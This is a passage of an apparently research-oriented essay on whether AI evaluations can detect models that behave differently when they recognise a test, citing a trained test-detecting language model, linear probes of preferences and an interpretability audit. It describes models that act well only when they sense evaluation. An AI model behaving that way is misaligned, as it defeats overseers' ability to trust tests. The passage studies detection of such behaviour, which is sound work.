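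Tests by OpenAI and Apollo indicate that the second assumption is true of some models. It is less clear how often training produces a model whose objective differs from the one it appears to have in tests. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was in real use. With the original wording of these instructions, it chose the right label every time. Ordinary training methods can therefore produce such a model when someone sets out to make one, but the experiment doesn't show that they tend to produce one by accident.

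The model's switch also became unreliable when Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the announcements. The model then gave the right label only 15.9 per cent of the time and no valid label in two-thirds of cases. A tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd. More generally, testers can give a model the same task with and without a suspected cue and compare the results, just as they can vary the stated purpose of the work, but they can only do this for cues they have thought of.

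### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that behave identically in a test may still compute their answers differently. Santos-Grueiro therefore argues that testers should record internal activity as well as behaviour. A tester who could read this activity could distinguish a model that checks for signs of a test before it answers from one that doesn't.

Researchers can extract some information about preferences from models' internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple formula, called a *linear probe*, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity that a description of the outcome produces. In larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. However, the researchers had trained it on those same kinds of choices, so it can't show that the choices revealed the right preferences. It also doesn't show that the model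 uses this information when it chooses, because the activity could predict choices without influencing them. To test whether it influences them, an experimenter would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices change.

Even then, the observer has to interpret the activity. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's poker programs, a language model comes without labels, so researchers label a pattern of activity by noting when it appears. A pattern that appears whenever a model is being tested might mean that the model has recognised the test, or only that the prompt is long and formal, as test prompts often are.

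Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that access to internals would solve the problem in general, or that present tools are good enough for firm guarantees. It is still unclear whether a particular internal feature reflects a stable objective or just a habit tied to certain conditions. The audit by Marks and colleagues is encouraging because the teams that succeeded could look inside the model. But they also had its training data, so we can't tell from their success how much the internal evidence contributed.

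Evidence from inside a model could be useful before anyone can read the model's objective directly. If a tool could reliably detect when a model had recognised a test, testers could set those runs aside and judge the model by the rest. They would first have to check the tool on models they had trained to react to known cues. The tool might still miss cues that an ordinary model had learned for itself, and the remaining runs would then include some in which the model behaved well because it had recognised the test.
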